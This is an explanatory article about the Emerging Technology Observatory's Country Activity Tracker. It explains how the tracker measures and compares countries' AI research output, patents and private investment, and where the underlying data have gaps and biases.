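# The Country Activity Tracker: how it compares countries' AI research, patents and investment

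## What is the Country Activity Tracker, and what does it measure?

The Country Activity Tracker (CAT) is a free online dashboard that compares countries' activity in artificial intelligence (AI). Its metrics fall into three groups: research publications, patents, and private investment in AI companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the tracker. ETO is the public data platform of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University.

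CAT has no metric group for talent, so it does not show how many AI researchers or engineers a country has, trains or attracts. PATHWISE, a separate ETO tool, deals with talent, but according to the overview page CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* it covers regions of the United States, so it does not compare countries.

CAT does not combine its metrics into an overall score. It shows counts and dollar amounts for one metric group at a time, so users who want to know which country leads in AI have to decide for themselves how much weight to give papers, patents and investment.

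### Origin and purpose

CSET released the first version, a beta, on its website on 18 August 2022. On the beta's "about" page, CSET explained that it built the tool because existing indices only partly answered policy questions, such as how a country compares with others and with whom it collaborates, and because most discussion treated AI as a single field. A country's overall total can hide a strength in computer vision (software that interprets images) or a lack of investment in AI for agriculture. CSET thought this kind of detail could help governments choose partners for cooperation agreements or understand a market.

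CSET intended the tool for its own analysts and others working on technology policy. *CSET Launches Tool for Exploration of Global AI Ecosystem* (Hunter, 2022) introduced it to computing researchers on the day of its release and named researchers and policymakers as its users. Hunter also reprinted CSET's warning that the beta lacked some of the indicators relevant to AI development and did not cover every country in every metric group. CSET added in its announcement that the data were "not necessarily representative of a country's tech sector." The Emerging Technology Observatory's current *Documentation* for CAT gives a milder warning, describing the metric groups as meaningful but not exhaustive.

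The tool soon moved from CSET's site to ETO, which CSET launched on 28 September 2022. ETO's launch announcement listed CAT among the platform's first three resources, with thanks to the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy for funding. An updated version of CAT with a changed list of AI subfields followed on 19 October.

Since then the change log has recorded two major data updates, on 22 November 2023 and 6 October 2025. Both followed changes to the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), CSET's collection of scholarly articles, which supplies the research figures. Around the time of the 2023 update, ETO could no longer use CNKI, a Chinese source of publications. ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* warned users of a sister tool that many Chinese-language publications had disappeared from the data as a result. For the 2025 update, according to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*,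 the developers built a new process for matching authors' organizations to countries, revised the classification of research fields, and dropped Web of Science, a commercial index of publications. Dropping it removed roughly 7% of the publications in the corpus, a loss that ETO found was fairly even across regions and fields.

### A session with the tool

Users start at a selection bar along the top of the page, where the "Dataset" menu sets the metric group for everything below it. They then choose one or more countries from a list that also includes some territories, regions such as Africa and Oceania, and political blocs such as the EU and NATO. Choosing a bloc shows each member separately by default, but a checkbox combines them into a single figure.

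The last menu narrows the view from "all AI" to a subfield or an area of application. Its options depend on the metric group. For research, they include computer vision, robotics and natural language processing (software that handles human language). For patents, they include themes such as transportation and energy management, and for investment, lines of business such as finance and education. These lists do not fully match, so a user cannot always follow one subfield from papers to patents to investment. This somewhat limits the tool in the area where CSET hoped to improve on older indices.

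ETO's introductory tour, *Keeping up with AI around the world*, compares computer vision research output over time in the United States, China, France and Japan. It then compares AI patents for the life sciences at the American and Chinese patent offices, and lists the Southeast Asian AI companies that have attracted the most venture capital since 2010. Singapore's companies on that list were well ahead of those from Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam.

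The tables below the national trends show activity across borders. The research table counts articles that authors in two countries wrote together. For patents, the "Cross-filing activity" table shows where inventors sought protection for the same invention in more than one jurisdiction. The investment table shows the number or total value of deals that included at least one investor from a given country. It uses the full value of each deal because investors rarely disclose how much each of them put in. If an American and a Japanese fund join in a $100 million deal, the table counts the full $100 million for both countries, even if the Japanese fund contributed only $5 million. Adding up the countries' totals would therefore overstate the money invested.

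CAT also has "top ten" lists of authors, patent owners and companies. It ranks authors by citations to the articles they published while working in a given country, leaving out anyone with fewer than five articles in the past ten years. A professor who wrote highly cited work in the United States and then in Japan could appear in both countries' lists. CAT ranks patent owners by the patents a given patent office has granted them. ETO does not standardize the names of owners and companies in its sources, so a firm whose name is spelled two ways may have its patents split between them. The lists are best for finding names to look into, and ETO advises against using CAT to study individual authors, inventors or publishing organizations.

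The page's web address includes the selections, so a user can copy it to return to the same view later. The figures may have changed by then.

### Affiliation, data editions and the "complete" flag

The tracker assigns an article to the country where the author's affiliation, the organization the author lists on the article, is located, regardless of the author's nationality or birthplace. *Country AI Activity Metrics*, ETO's documentation for the national figures, gives the example of a Professor Smith, born and raised in Chicago, who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas articles still count for the United States, and her later articles count for Japan. The research figures therefore show where people worked when they published, not how many American or Chinese scientists work in AI.

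"Country" has a loose meaning in the tool. ETO's *Documentation* for the MAC applies the word to any place with its own code in the international standard for country names. These places include some territories and special administrative regions, which may or may not appear separately from the state they belong to.

A data edition is the state of the data at one update. Each new edition can add recent years and revise old ones. Our World in Data, a website that republishes CAT's research figures, used an edition covering 2015 to 2023 in *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025). In *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), it used an edition covering 2016 to 2024, which it retrieved on 27 April 2026.

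Revisions to old years are easier to miss. When ETO improved its matching of organizations to countries in 2025, it added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and some publication counts went down. A country's total for 2020 can therefore fall between editions even if no papers were withdrawn. Comparisons between countries or years are safest within one edition. A figure from a 2023 report may differ from the tool's current figure because AI research has changed, because ETO's sources and methods have changed, or both.

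Even within an edition, the latest years are not comparable with earlier ones, because articles and patents take time to reach the databases ETO uses. A user could easily mistake the missing records for a fall in a country's output, so ETO adds a "complete" column to most of its yearly tables. The value is "true" for years in which ETO considers its data materially complete and "false" for years that call for caution.

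ETO applies the flag by judgment, and the documentation gives no numerical threshold for it. For publications, ETO's conservative rule of thumb is that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. Patent data takes much longer to become complete. According to ETO's *Documentation* for data on AI activity in companies, the last three complete years of patent data are typically between three and six years in the past.

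The flag is also missing from the yearly citation table, because ETO had not yet worked out how incomplete its recent citation counts were, and from the tables that add up all years for each country. Those totals mix complete years with incomplete ones, so the yearly tables are better for anyone who needs to know which years a figure covers.

### The public datasets

CSET's terms for the beta barred users from collecting its contents with web scrapers or other automated or semi-automated tools. But in December 2024, ETO published *Direct access to our data*, which invited users to take the figures and work with them on their own. It posted version 1.0.0 of *Country AI Activity Metrics* (2024) on Zenodo, an online repository for research data, on 10 December. Version 1.2.0 followed a week later and has since been replaced by a newer version.

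This dataset supplies CAT's national figures. Its tables cover all the metric groups and give one number for each combination of country, field and year, such as the number of AI articles from France in 2021.

Its companion, Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics, supplies the figures on joint research. Each row covers a pair of countries. In an example from ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset, an article with authors from New York University, Oxford University and Peking University counts once for each pair among the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Adding a second American university to the article would not change these counts. Besides AI, the dataset covers cybersecurity and chip design and fabrication.

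ETO leaves out any year in which a pair of countries has fewer than 25 joint publications in a field, because errors in linking authors to institutions could distort such small numbers. This is sensible, but it means that a blank can stand for anything from 0 to 24 joint publications, and a pair whose output hovers around the cutoff will drop in and out of the data.

The two datasets do not contain everything on the dashboard. The "top ten" lists and the tables on cross-border patents and investment draw on other data, some of it from commercial providers. Outside researchers can download the national totals and joint-publication counts, but they have to copy the rest from the dashboard.

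### How current the tool is

ETO promises to update CAT's data at least once a quarter and says the process behind the national dataset normally runs every month, with occasional pauses. Actual updates have been less frequent than either schedule. ETO stopped updating many of its resources around late 2024 to early 2025 while the developers replaced sources in the MAC, and CAT did not get its major data update until October 2025. In June 2026, CAT's page still listed its last update as 11 December 2025, so ETO had missed at least one quarterly update. The page also still credited Web of Science, about eight months after ETO announced the source's removal. This is probably a leftover line, but it could mislead readers about where the numbers come from.

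There is no clear sign that CAT has been updated since December 2025. In November 2026, ETO's blog had recent posts about new data for two other tools, the Supply Chain Explorer and the Research Almanac, but none about CAT. This is weak evidence, since ETO's list of posts has no announcement of the December 2025 update either. ETO has not retired CAT. Its homepage still listed the tool and both of its datasets on 3 December 2026, though ETO had closed PARAT, its tracker of AI activity in companies, on 11 May.

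The delay matters less for research metrics than for investment metrics. The Research Almanac draws on the same corpus of articles as CAT, and when ETO refreshed it in August 2026, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gave 2024 as the last year of its data. The CAT figures that Our World in Data retrieved in April also end in 2024, so users interested in research have lost little. Investment figures become outdated much faster, and an edition from December 2025 contains no deals from 2026.

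## How does the tool count a country's AI research?

CAT takes its research figures from the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), which holds more than 280 million scholarly articles. An invented example shows how an article enters a country's total. Three researchers, one each at New York University, Oxford University and Peking University, write a paper on computer vision. In December 2021 they post it on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers share papers, often before formal publication. A journal publishes it in 2022.

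### Collecting articles and removing duplicates

ETO collects records for the corpus every week from five sources: arXiv, the open indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the machine learning site Papers with Code, and the commercial database The Lens. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, December 2024) listed a sixth source, Web of Science. ETO has since dropped it but still credits it on CAT's page.

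The invented paper would probably appear in several of these sources, and its arXiv and journal versions might have separate records. To avoid counting it more than once, ETO strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts and then compares the records. It treats two records as the same article if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They match on at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (a permanent identification code for a publication).
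- They match on one of those items and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- Their combined titles and abstracts are almost identical, and they have the same year.

ETO excludes a record from this comparison if its title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times in the corpus, because short, generic records produce many false matches.

The two versions of the invented paper share a title and the authors' last names, so ETO merges them even though their years differ. It keeps the earlier year, so the paper counts for 2021. If the authors had changed the title, abstract and references for the journal, the matching last names would not have been enough, and the paper might have been counted twice. ETO also sometimes makes the opposite error, merging two different articles. ETO's *Our roadmap for the Map of Science and Merged Academic Corpus* describes both errors as already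 rare but gives no rates.

### Deciding what counts as AI

AI research has no agreed definition, so CSET used arXiv's subject tags as a working one (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020, *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*). Authors choose these tags when they post papers, and arXiv's editors can revise them. In effect, an article counts as AI if a model predicts that it would get an AI tag on arXiv.

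The current models are versions of SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific text. For each subject, CSET trained a separate version on the titles and abstracts of tagged arXiv papers, and ran it on the rest of the corpus. An article labeled as computer vision, robotics or natural language processing automatically gets the AI label too, so the invented paper would count as AI even if the general AI model missed it. The labels apply across academic disciplines, so a medical journal article about reading X-rays with a neural network can also count as AI research.

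The models cover only articles from 2010 onward that have a title or abstract in English. About half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract, so a model often has only the title as input.

In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) give some idea of how often the AI label is wrong. They used OpenAI's GPT models to label articles and trained a new classifier on the results. It sorted 82% of the test articles correctly into AI and not AI, nine percentage points more than the model trained on arXiv's tags, which must therefore have scored about 73%. That model's error rate of roughly one in four is high for a label on which every research figure in CAT depends. But the error rate alone does not show whether the total is too high or too low, since wrongly included articles can offset missing ones.

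Precision is the share of labelled articles that belong to the subject, and recall is the share of articles on the subject that receive the label. Aiken and colleagues reported a precision of 80% and a recall of 75% for a cybersecurity model that CSET trained in the same way as the AI model.

### The AI safety and LLM labels

arXiv has no tag that would serve for AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition, which includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. Its staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them, and the two sets of judgments agreed 75% of the time. Even people working from the same written definition disagreed about one article in four, which limits how well any model could do.

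ETO used some of those judgments to write 83 rough rules, most of which checked for particular words, phrases or dates. It then used the rules to assign provisional labels to a larger set that included 15,000 unmarked AI articles, and trained the final model on those labels.

The model has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Suppose a country has published 1,000 AI safety articles. The model would find about 798 of them and wrongly add about 294 others, for a total of 1,092. That total is 9% too high, but more than a quarter of the articles in it are not about AI safety. CAT's AI safety figures are therefore more useful as rough totals than as a guide to which articles are about safety.

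To identify articles about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, ETO used an existing LLM, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of training its own model. ETO prompted Gemini to summarize each article in a sentence from its title and abstract, then used a second prompt to have it decide from that summary whether the article was relevant to LLM development. This method identified 58,764 articles published since 2010. Aiken and colleagues reported that it had a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%. At that precision, about 7,000 of the articles would be mistakes.

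Despite the perfect recall, the tool can still miss LLM papers. ETO gives Gemini only articles that already have the AI label, so an LLM paper that the AI model misses cannot get the LLM label. The same is true of AI safety papers.

These are all overall scores, so they do not show whether the models work equally well on American and Chinese papers. That matters more than the overall error rate when comparing countries, because if the models make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, each country's share of the total will still be about right.

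### Linking authors to countries

To find out where the authors worked, ETO next takes each affiliation as the source recorded it and uses its own software to match different versions of an organization's name. Where possible, it links the organization to the Research Organization Registry, a public list that gives each institution an identification code and a country. For organizations not on the list, ETO uses its software to try to identify the country.

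The data for this process has large gaps. ETO reports that 21% of articles in the corpus have no author data and 28% of distinct organizations have no country. According to ETO's documentation for the Research Almanac, articles without this information can still count toward the worldwide total for a subject but may not count for any country.

The second figure, 28%, is a share of organizations rather than articles, and it counts each organization once, however much it publishes. For example, seven universities might publish 100 articles each and three clinics one each, with no joint articles. If ETO cannot match the clinics to a country, 30% of the organizations have no country, but only 3 of the 703 articles are affected. An article by authors at several organizations can also count for a country as long as ETO can match at least one of those organizations. The share of articles without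 a country could therefore be much lower than 28%, though the missing author data pushes it up.

Both percentages also describe the whole corpus, which covers every discipline and many older articles. The gaps for AI articles since 2010 may be quite different, and ETO gives no separate figures for them.

### Full and fractional counting

CAT uses full counting, so an article counts as one whole article for every country with at least one affiliated author. The invented paper adds one to each of the totals for the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and would do so even if it had ten authors in New York and one in Oxford.

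This makes the national totals add up to more than the number of articles. Suppose American and Chinese researchers publish 100 articles in a year. Of these, 40 have authors only in the United States, 40 have authors only in China, and 20 have authors in both. The tool counts 60 articles for each country, for a total of 120.

Fractional counting would divide each joint article between the countries, so that its shares add up to one. Each country would get its own 40 articles plus half of the 20 joint ones, which makes 50 each and 100 in total.

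The choice of method matters more when collaboration changes. If the next year's 100 articles are 30 American, 30 Chinese and 40 joint, each country's full count rises from 60 to 70, while its fractional count stays at 50. CAT would show both countries' output growing by about 17%, although together they published no more articles than before. Full counting also favors countries that do most of their research with foreign partners. A small country with 20 articles, all written jointly with Americans, gets 20 under full counting and 10 under fractional counting.

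Full counting is a reasonable way to measure how many articles a country's researchers took part in. It is less suitable for calculating a country's share of world output, and anyone who adds up national totals will count articles with authors from more than one country more than once.

Similarly, in the collaboration data, ETO counts a joint article once for every pair of countries on it, so the invented paper counts three times and an article from ten countries counts 45 times. Adding up a country's joint articles across all its partners therefore overstates how many it has.

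The tool omits any year in which a pair of countries has fewer than 25 joint articles, which has the opposite effect. This matters most in small fields such as AI safety. If two countries published 24 joint articles on AI safety every year for five years, they would have 120 in all, and none would appear in the data.

### Missing Chinese-language articles

The best-documented gap in the research figures is in their coverage of China. The corpus for the 2022 beta included CNKI, China's largest database of academic literature, according to CSET's methodology page for that version, *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*. CSET's model could label only English-language publications, so CSET also searched for AI papers using English and Chinese key phrases. ETO has since lost access to CNKI, and its current description of the AI label mentions no Chinese key phrases. An article whose title and abstract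 are only in Chinese now gets no AI label, even if it is in the corpus.

This makes China's total too low compared with that of the United States, whose researchers publish mostly in English. It is hard to say by how much, but two studies of OpenAlex, one of the corpus's remaining sources, illustrate the problem.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, checked OpenAlex against a list of 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals and found only 37% of them. For the journals it did include, OpenAlex had 24% of the articles held by Wanfang, a Chinese database. In industrial technology, the category in which Chinese libraries place computing, OpenAlex included 34% of the journals and 27% of the articles in those journals. *Beyond openness* also cites statistics showing that Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences published about 997,300 articles in 2023, while researchers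 in China published about 728,700 in the international journals of the Science Citation Index.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for CAT, because they cover all subjects and AI researchers in China may publish in English more often than those in other fields. The corpus may also get some of the missing articles from its other sources. But an article in OpenAlex may still not count for China. Only 68% of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues found there had any text giving the authors' affiliations, which ETO needs to assign a country. Many records also listed only the first author, so any collaboration with co-authors abroad would be missing from the data.

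OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese publications has also changed over time. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated why China's output in OpenAlex seemed to catch up with that of the United States by 2011 and then fell sharply until 2016. They traced the fall to CNKI, which supplied 60–70% of the Chinese publications in their data from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016. OpenAlex had labelled the CNKI papers as English, but nearly all of those the researchers checked by hand were in Chinese.

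Papers like these often have English titles or abstracts, so ETO's models can label them as AI. CAT may therefore include more Chinese-language papers from the early 2010s than from later years, which would make China's growth since then look slower than it was. A comparison that starts in 2016 largely avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues found that from 2016 on, OpenAlex's count of English-language publications from China was almost identical to the counts in Web of Science and Scopus, another commercial index.

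That result suggests that CAT gives a fair picture of China's recent research in English, but not of all its research. This bias matters when reading a ranking, because adding the missing Chinese-language papers would widen any lead CAT shows for China over the United States in AI articles, and might erase a narrow US lead.

Indonesia has this kind of problem too. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAlex had labelled a fairly high proportion of Indonesian-language papers as English, but few Korean-language ones. In 2022, Indonesia ranked among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex but not in other databases. A comparison of China with Indonesia could therefore include many local-language papers for one country but not the other.

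### Missing affiliations and recent years

A newer problem, which could affect every country, is that OpenAlex often lacks the institutions of recent articles' authors. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined more than 13 million articles in journals from 25 publishers. OpenAlex's September 2025 data listed an author's institution for 95% of the articles from 2023, but for only 61% of those from 2025. After OpenAlex released a new version of its database in November, the figures fell to 84% and 54%. Elsevier's journals were the most affected, with an institution listed for just 6.3% of their 2025 articles. Jahn thought the likely causes were technical faults in OpenAlex and publishers that did not share affiliations with Crossref, a registry of publications that OpenAlex relies on.

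It is unclear whether this loss has affected CAT. ETO matches organizations itself, which protects it from faults in OpenAlex's matching, but it still needs the original affiliation text, which Jahn found had also become scarcer. Other sources in the corpus may fill some of the gaps. CAT's December 2025 update came about a month after the new OpenAlex release, and ETO does not mention the loss in its documentation.

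Most of the loss would fall within the latest two years, which ETO warns may be incomplete. But the November release also removed affiliations from older articles, including many from 2023. A country's count for a year that ETO marks as complete could therefore fall only because OpenAlex no longer lists where the authors worked.

OpenAlex has since repaired part of the damage. According to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), it added 23.9 million affiliation texts to the table it uses to identify institutions, which restored the links for about 20 million works. This may not help CAT much, since ETO does not rely on those links and the repair came after the tool's last known update.

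### Research that nobody publishes

The last problem is that some research never becomes public, so better databases would not capture it. ETO gives military and commercial work as examples, and says it has no way of knowing how much there is or how it would change the results. A university group that publishes five small studies adds five to its country's total, but a new training method that a company keeps secret isn't counted. The figures are therefore likely to understate AI research most in countries where companies and armed forces do a large share of it. The United States and China both have large private and military research programs, so it is hard to tell which country's research is undercounted more.

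## How does the tool count patents and investment, and what does it say about talent?

Some commercial AI work appears in patents but never in journals. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, typically 20 years, and in return the inventor must publicly describe how it works. CAT's patent data cover 52 patent offices and come from The Lens, PATSTAT (the European Patent Office's worldwide database) and 1790 Analytics, a patent analysis firm.

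### Selecting AI patents

Some patent offices assign applications codes that classify them by technology. CSET and 1790 Analytics use these codes together with keywords to search for AI patents. In *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas and Murdick (2020) explained that they adapted the codes and keywords from a 2019 study by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, and narrowed them to get a smaller, more focused set of patents. They did not report how many irrelevant patents the search includes or how many AI patents it misses, so its accuracy is harder to judge than that of the research labels.

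The tool also uses codes and keywords to sort the patents into themes. A patent for a self-driving car that uses machine learning to understand speech could count under machine learning, speech processing and transportation. Adding up a country's patent counts across themes therefore counts some patents more than once.

Patent law limits what any search can find. In the United States, an algorithm counts as an abstract idea. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision, applicants have had to show more than an algorithm running on an ordinary computer, such as a machine that works better or a treatment for a disease. A general advance in machine learning may therefore show up less in the patent data than a product that uses it.

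### Counting inventions instead of documents

A US patent protects an invention only in the United States, so inventors often apply in several places for the same invention. CAT groups all the applications and grants for one invention into a patent family and counts the family as one patent. It assigns each family the year of its first application anywhere in the world and one "priority country," the jurisdiction where the inventor first applied. CAT treats a family as granted if it contains at least one granted patent, and otherwise as an application.

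The Emerging Technology Observatory illustrates this with an inventor, Jane, who has invented a robot and a piece of software. Jane receives a patent on the robot from the European Patent Office (EPO) and also applies for one in China. Her only application for the software is to the EPO. These filings produce at least four documents, but CAT counts two patents, a granted one for the robot and an application for the software, both under the EPO. The Chinese application does not add to China's total.

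If the EPO later grants the software patent, CAT will add it to the granted patents for the year Jane first applied, not the year of the grant. When a German inventor files first at the EPO, CAT counts the filing under the EPO instead of Germany, so it probably understates patenting by European countries.

CAT's dataset contains more than 360,000 AI patent families. *DeepInnovation AI* (Gong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset, DeepInnovationAI, with 2,356,204 AI patent records, over six times as many. Part of the gap arises because DeepInnovationAI has one record for each patent number and does not group records into families, so Jane's two inventions could take up several records.

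Counting documents instead of families probably explains only part of the difference. Thomas and Murdick's 2020 database had 287,532 documents in 155,770 families, or about 1.8 documents per family. At that ratio, DeepInnovationAI's records would make up nearly 1.3 million families, still more than three times CAT's total. DeepInnovationAI covers 1960 to 2020, so it may gain some older patents, but it has none from after 2020.

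Much of the remaining difference probably comes from a looser definition of AI. Gong and colleagues first filtered patents by keywords and classification codes. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 label patents as AI or not from their titles and abstracts, and used those labels to train smaller models that classified the rest. On 6,000 patents that people had labeled by hand, the final model found 99.2% of the AI patents but wrongly accepted about 16% of the others. Of the patents it labeled as AI, 80.7% were AI patents according to the hand labels.

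That precision depends on how common AI patents are, and they made up roughly four in ten of the patents in the test. If only 100 of every 1,000 patents were about AI, a model with the same error rates would find 99 of them and wrongly add about 147 others, so most of the patents it labeled as AI would be mistakes. Gong and colleagues' initial filter should keep the real share above 10%, but their total could still be much too high. CAT's narrower search may instead miss patents that a reasonable reader would call AI.

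### The first filing and the inventor's country

ETO's *Country Activity Tracker* documentation describes the place of first filing as generally a good proxy for where an invention comes from. ETO also warns that about half of the applications at the US patent office come from overseas. The proxy can still hold because many foreign applicants have already filed at home.

Suppose the US patent office receives 100 applications for AI inventions, 50 from inventors in the United States and 50 from inventors abroad. If 40 of the foreign inventors applied in their own countries first, CAT assigns those 40 patent families to those countries. It assigns the other 60 to the United States, and 50 of those (83%) have US inventors. Follow-up filings of this kind are common. In Thomas and Murdick's database, 34,713 AI applications outside the United States followed a first filing in the United States,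 and 5,237 applications outside China followed a first filing in China. Neither figure includes applications made through the international patent system.

Thomas and Murdick tested the proxy on 7,335 machine learning applications published in 2019. The priority country matched the country of the first-named inventor in 81% of cases and the country of the patent's owner in 85%. This is accurate enough to compare countries whose totals are far apart. But the test gives no separate rates for each country, and some countries may have higher error rates than others. If Canadian inventors often file first in the United States, for example, counting their patents as American could remove a large part of Canada's total while barely changing the American one.

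Using the owner's country would cause other problems. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, holds some of its patents through a company in the Cayman Islands. In *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study that assigns granted AI patents to the applicant's country, the Cayman Islands rank among the world's top 20. The study also shows that a patent from an American firm's European subsidiary counts for Europe when assigned by applicant, but for the United States when assigned by parent company. Using the inventor's location also leaves it unclear who should get credit for an invention that IBM makes in a laboratory in China. In Thomas and Murdick's test, the owner's and the first inventor's countries matched only 81.5% of the time, about as often as either matched the priority country.

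### Waiting for patents to appear

Most patent offices keep applications confidential for 18 months, and some take years to release data on them. Approval takes even longer. In 2020, the US office took just under two years on average to grant a patent. Chinese applicants have up to three years to request an examination, so a grant there can take more than four years.

An application filed in Beijing in March 2024 would normally stay secret until September 2025. If its owner waited the full three years to request an examination, the patent might not be granted until 2028. CAT would at first miss the invention, then count it as an application and later as a granted patent, both times under 2024. Given the delays ETO reports for its patent data, the newest complete year in late 2026 would be about 2023, so the data for complete years would cover little of what inventors have done since chatbots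 became popular.

The delay also affects comparisons of countries' granted patents. Three-quarters of the Chinese AI patent families in Thomas and Murdick's database dated from 2017 or later. China had a much smaller share of granted families than the United States, but this may have been partly because examiners had not yet reached many of its applications.

### Patent counts and patent value

CAT counts an unexamined application as one patent, the same as an invention that other companies pay to use. This matters more when the quality of applications differs between countries. Chinese companies have received subsidies and tax breaks for filing, which may have encouraged them to file many weak applications. Thomas and Murdick cited figures for all technologies showing that China granted 26% of applications from domestic residents in 2017, compared with 68% of those from foreign residents.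 In 2016, 4% of Chinese applications were also filed overseas, compared with over 40% of American ones.

There were already signs that the quality of Chinese patents was improving. In 2019, China's patent office granted 45% of the applications it examined, a rate in line with more established patent systems. Chinese applicants' filings through the international patent system rose from 26,000 in 2014 to 59,000 in 2019. These figures are too old to show how good Chinese patents are now, but they are a reason not to treat a large patent count as proof of leadership or dismiss it as padding.

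Counting only granted patents excludes unexamined applications but still does not measure how important the patents are. IBM had one of the largest AI patent portfolios in Thomas and Murdick's data, yet its US patents scored lower than Google's and Amazon's on an index of how often later patents cited them. *Owning the Intelligence* likewise found that China led in granted AI patents from 2010 to 2023, while the United States led in citations. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because patents tend to cite others from their own country.

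### Which investments count

CAT's investment figures come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and deals. They cover equity investment, in which the investor receives a share of the company. This includes venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions, but not loans, grants or crowdfunding. CAT assigns each deal to the country where the company receiving the money is headquartered.

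ETO counts a privately held company as an AI company if it meets at least one of two criteria, which Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* describes as keywords and industry tags. In the 2022 beta, the keywords came from a CSET search of the companies' business descriptions, and the tag was Crunchbase's "artificial intelligence" label, which was based on submissions from registered users. The beta also had a third criterion, which counted companies with at least one AI publication or patent in PARAT, ETO's now-closed company tracker.

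If a company meets either criterion, CAT counts all the equity it raises as AI investment. For example, if a delivery company describes its route planning as AI and raises $200 million, CAT counts the full $200 million, even if the company spends most of it on trucks. The broad criteria help CAT find companies in small countries, but they also make the totals sensitive to how companies describe themselves.

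Counting acquisitions as "investment" is somewhat misleading, because the purchase price usually goes to a company's former owners and not into new research. It can also change how countries compare. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* (Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang, 2020) found that mergers and acquisitions outside China may have been worth more than venture capital there from 2015 to 2019. Including them considerably reduced China's share of the total.

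### Estimating undisclosed deals

Companies often keep the size of a deal secret. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) reports that around 40% of deal values are undisclosed. CAT therefore gives two totals. Disclosed investment adds up the published values, and estimated investment also includes estimates for the undisclosed ones.

For each deal without a published value, CSET used the median value of deals at a similar stage in the same country and year. For example, suppose five early rounds in one country have published values of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $30 million, and two similar rounds have none. Disclosed investment is $41 million. Counting the two other rounds at the median of $3 million each brings estimated investment to $47 million. The average is $8.2 million because of the one large round, so using it would have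 inflated the estimates for those two rounds.

The choice between the two totals can matter a great deal. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which Arnold adapted from CSET's report, gives both for 2019. Those figures come from Crunchbase and a second database, Refinitiv.

| Country | Disclosed, $ million | Estimated total, $ million | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
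| United States | 25,170 | 47,486 | 89% |
| China | 5,446 | 7,165 | 32% |
| Israel | 3,056 | 5,584 | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 1,655 | 2,575 | 56% |
| Japan | 510 | 1,574 | 209% |

American companies attracted 4.6 times as much investment as Chinese ones by disclosed value and 6.6 times as much by estimated value. Neither ratio is clearly better. Disclosed totals leave out some investment, especially where secrecy is common. The estimates are based on the assumption that secret deals resemble published ones, so they will be too high if companies mostly publicize their larger deals.

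### Investors from more than one country

The national investment totals depend only on where the company is, so a Chinese fund's stake in a Californian company adds to the US total, not China's. The cross-border table groups deals by investor and counts the full value of a deal toward each investor's country, even when that investor's contribution is unknown.

CSET ran into this problem when it studied American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Deals with at least one US investor were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money those companies raised, but CSET could not determine how much of it came from the United States. The $40.2 billion is therefore only an upper limit on what Americans invested in those deals.

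An investor's nationality is also approximate. CSET's 2022 method assigned a fund to the country where its managing firm had its headquarters, so a fund managed from San Francisco counted as American even if most of its money came from China.

### Big Tech and government money

The largest gap in the investment figures is the money that publicly traded companies spend on their own AI work. Google and Microsoft each had thousands of patents in *Owning the Intelligence*, and CAT counts their researchers' articles, but it leaves out this spending. CAT would count $10 billion that Microsoft spent on shares in a private AI company, but not $10 billion it spent on its own data centers. A private company also drops out of the figures when it goes public, so a country's total can fall because its AI companies have succeeded.

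Our World in Data says the investment data exclude government funding but include share purchases by sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state. A government can therefore raise its country's total by buying shares in AI companies, but not by giving them grants. This especially affects the comparison with China. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, concluded that US export controls had almost certainly led China's government to speed up funding for AI hardware and computing infrastructure. Any of that money given as grants would be missing from CAT.

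Even within the private market, a few deals can determine a year's total. S&P Global (2026), using its own data, estimated that worldwide AI investment rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $235 billion in 2025, and that rounds of at least $1 billion accounted for 82% of the increase. It also reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in February 2026, more than half the worldwide total for 2025. A sharp rise in US investment may therefore reflect one company's fundraising rather than growth across the industry.

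Our World in Data describes CSET's figure for 2026 as preliminary and likely to rise. The investment data behind CAT may therefore be newer than the dashboard's last listed update. Our World in Data also converts the amounts to 2021 dollars, so its figures will not match CAT's even when both use the same edition of the data.

### The closest thing to talent data

CAT's closest measure of talent is its list of the ten most-cited AI authors in each country. Because the list is limited to ten names, it doesn't show how many AI researchers a country has. It leaves out engineers who build AI systems but do not publish, and it can include researchers who have since left the country. The 2022 beta initially ranked authors by number of papers published rather than by citations.

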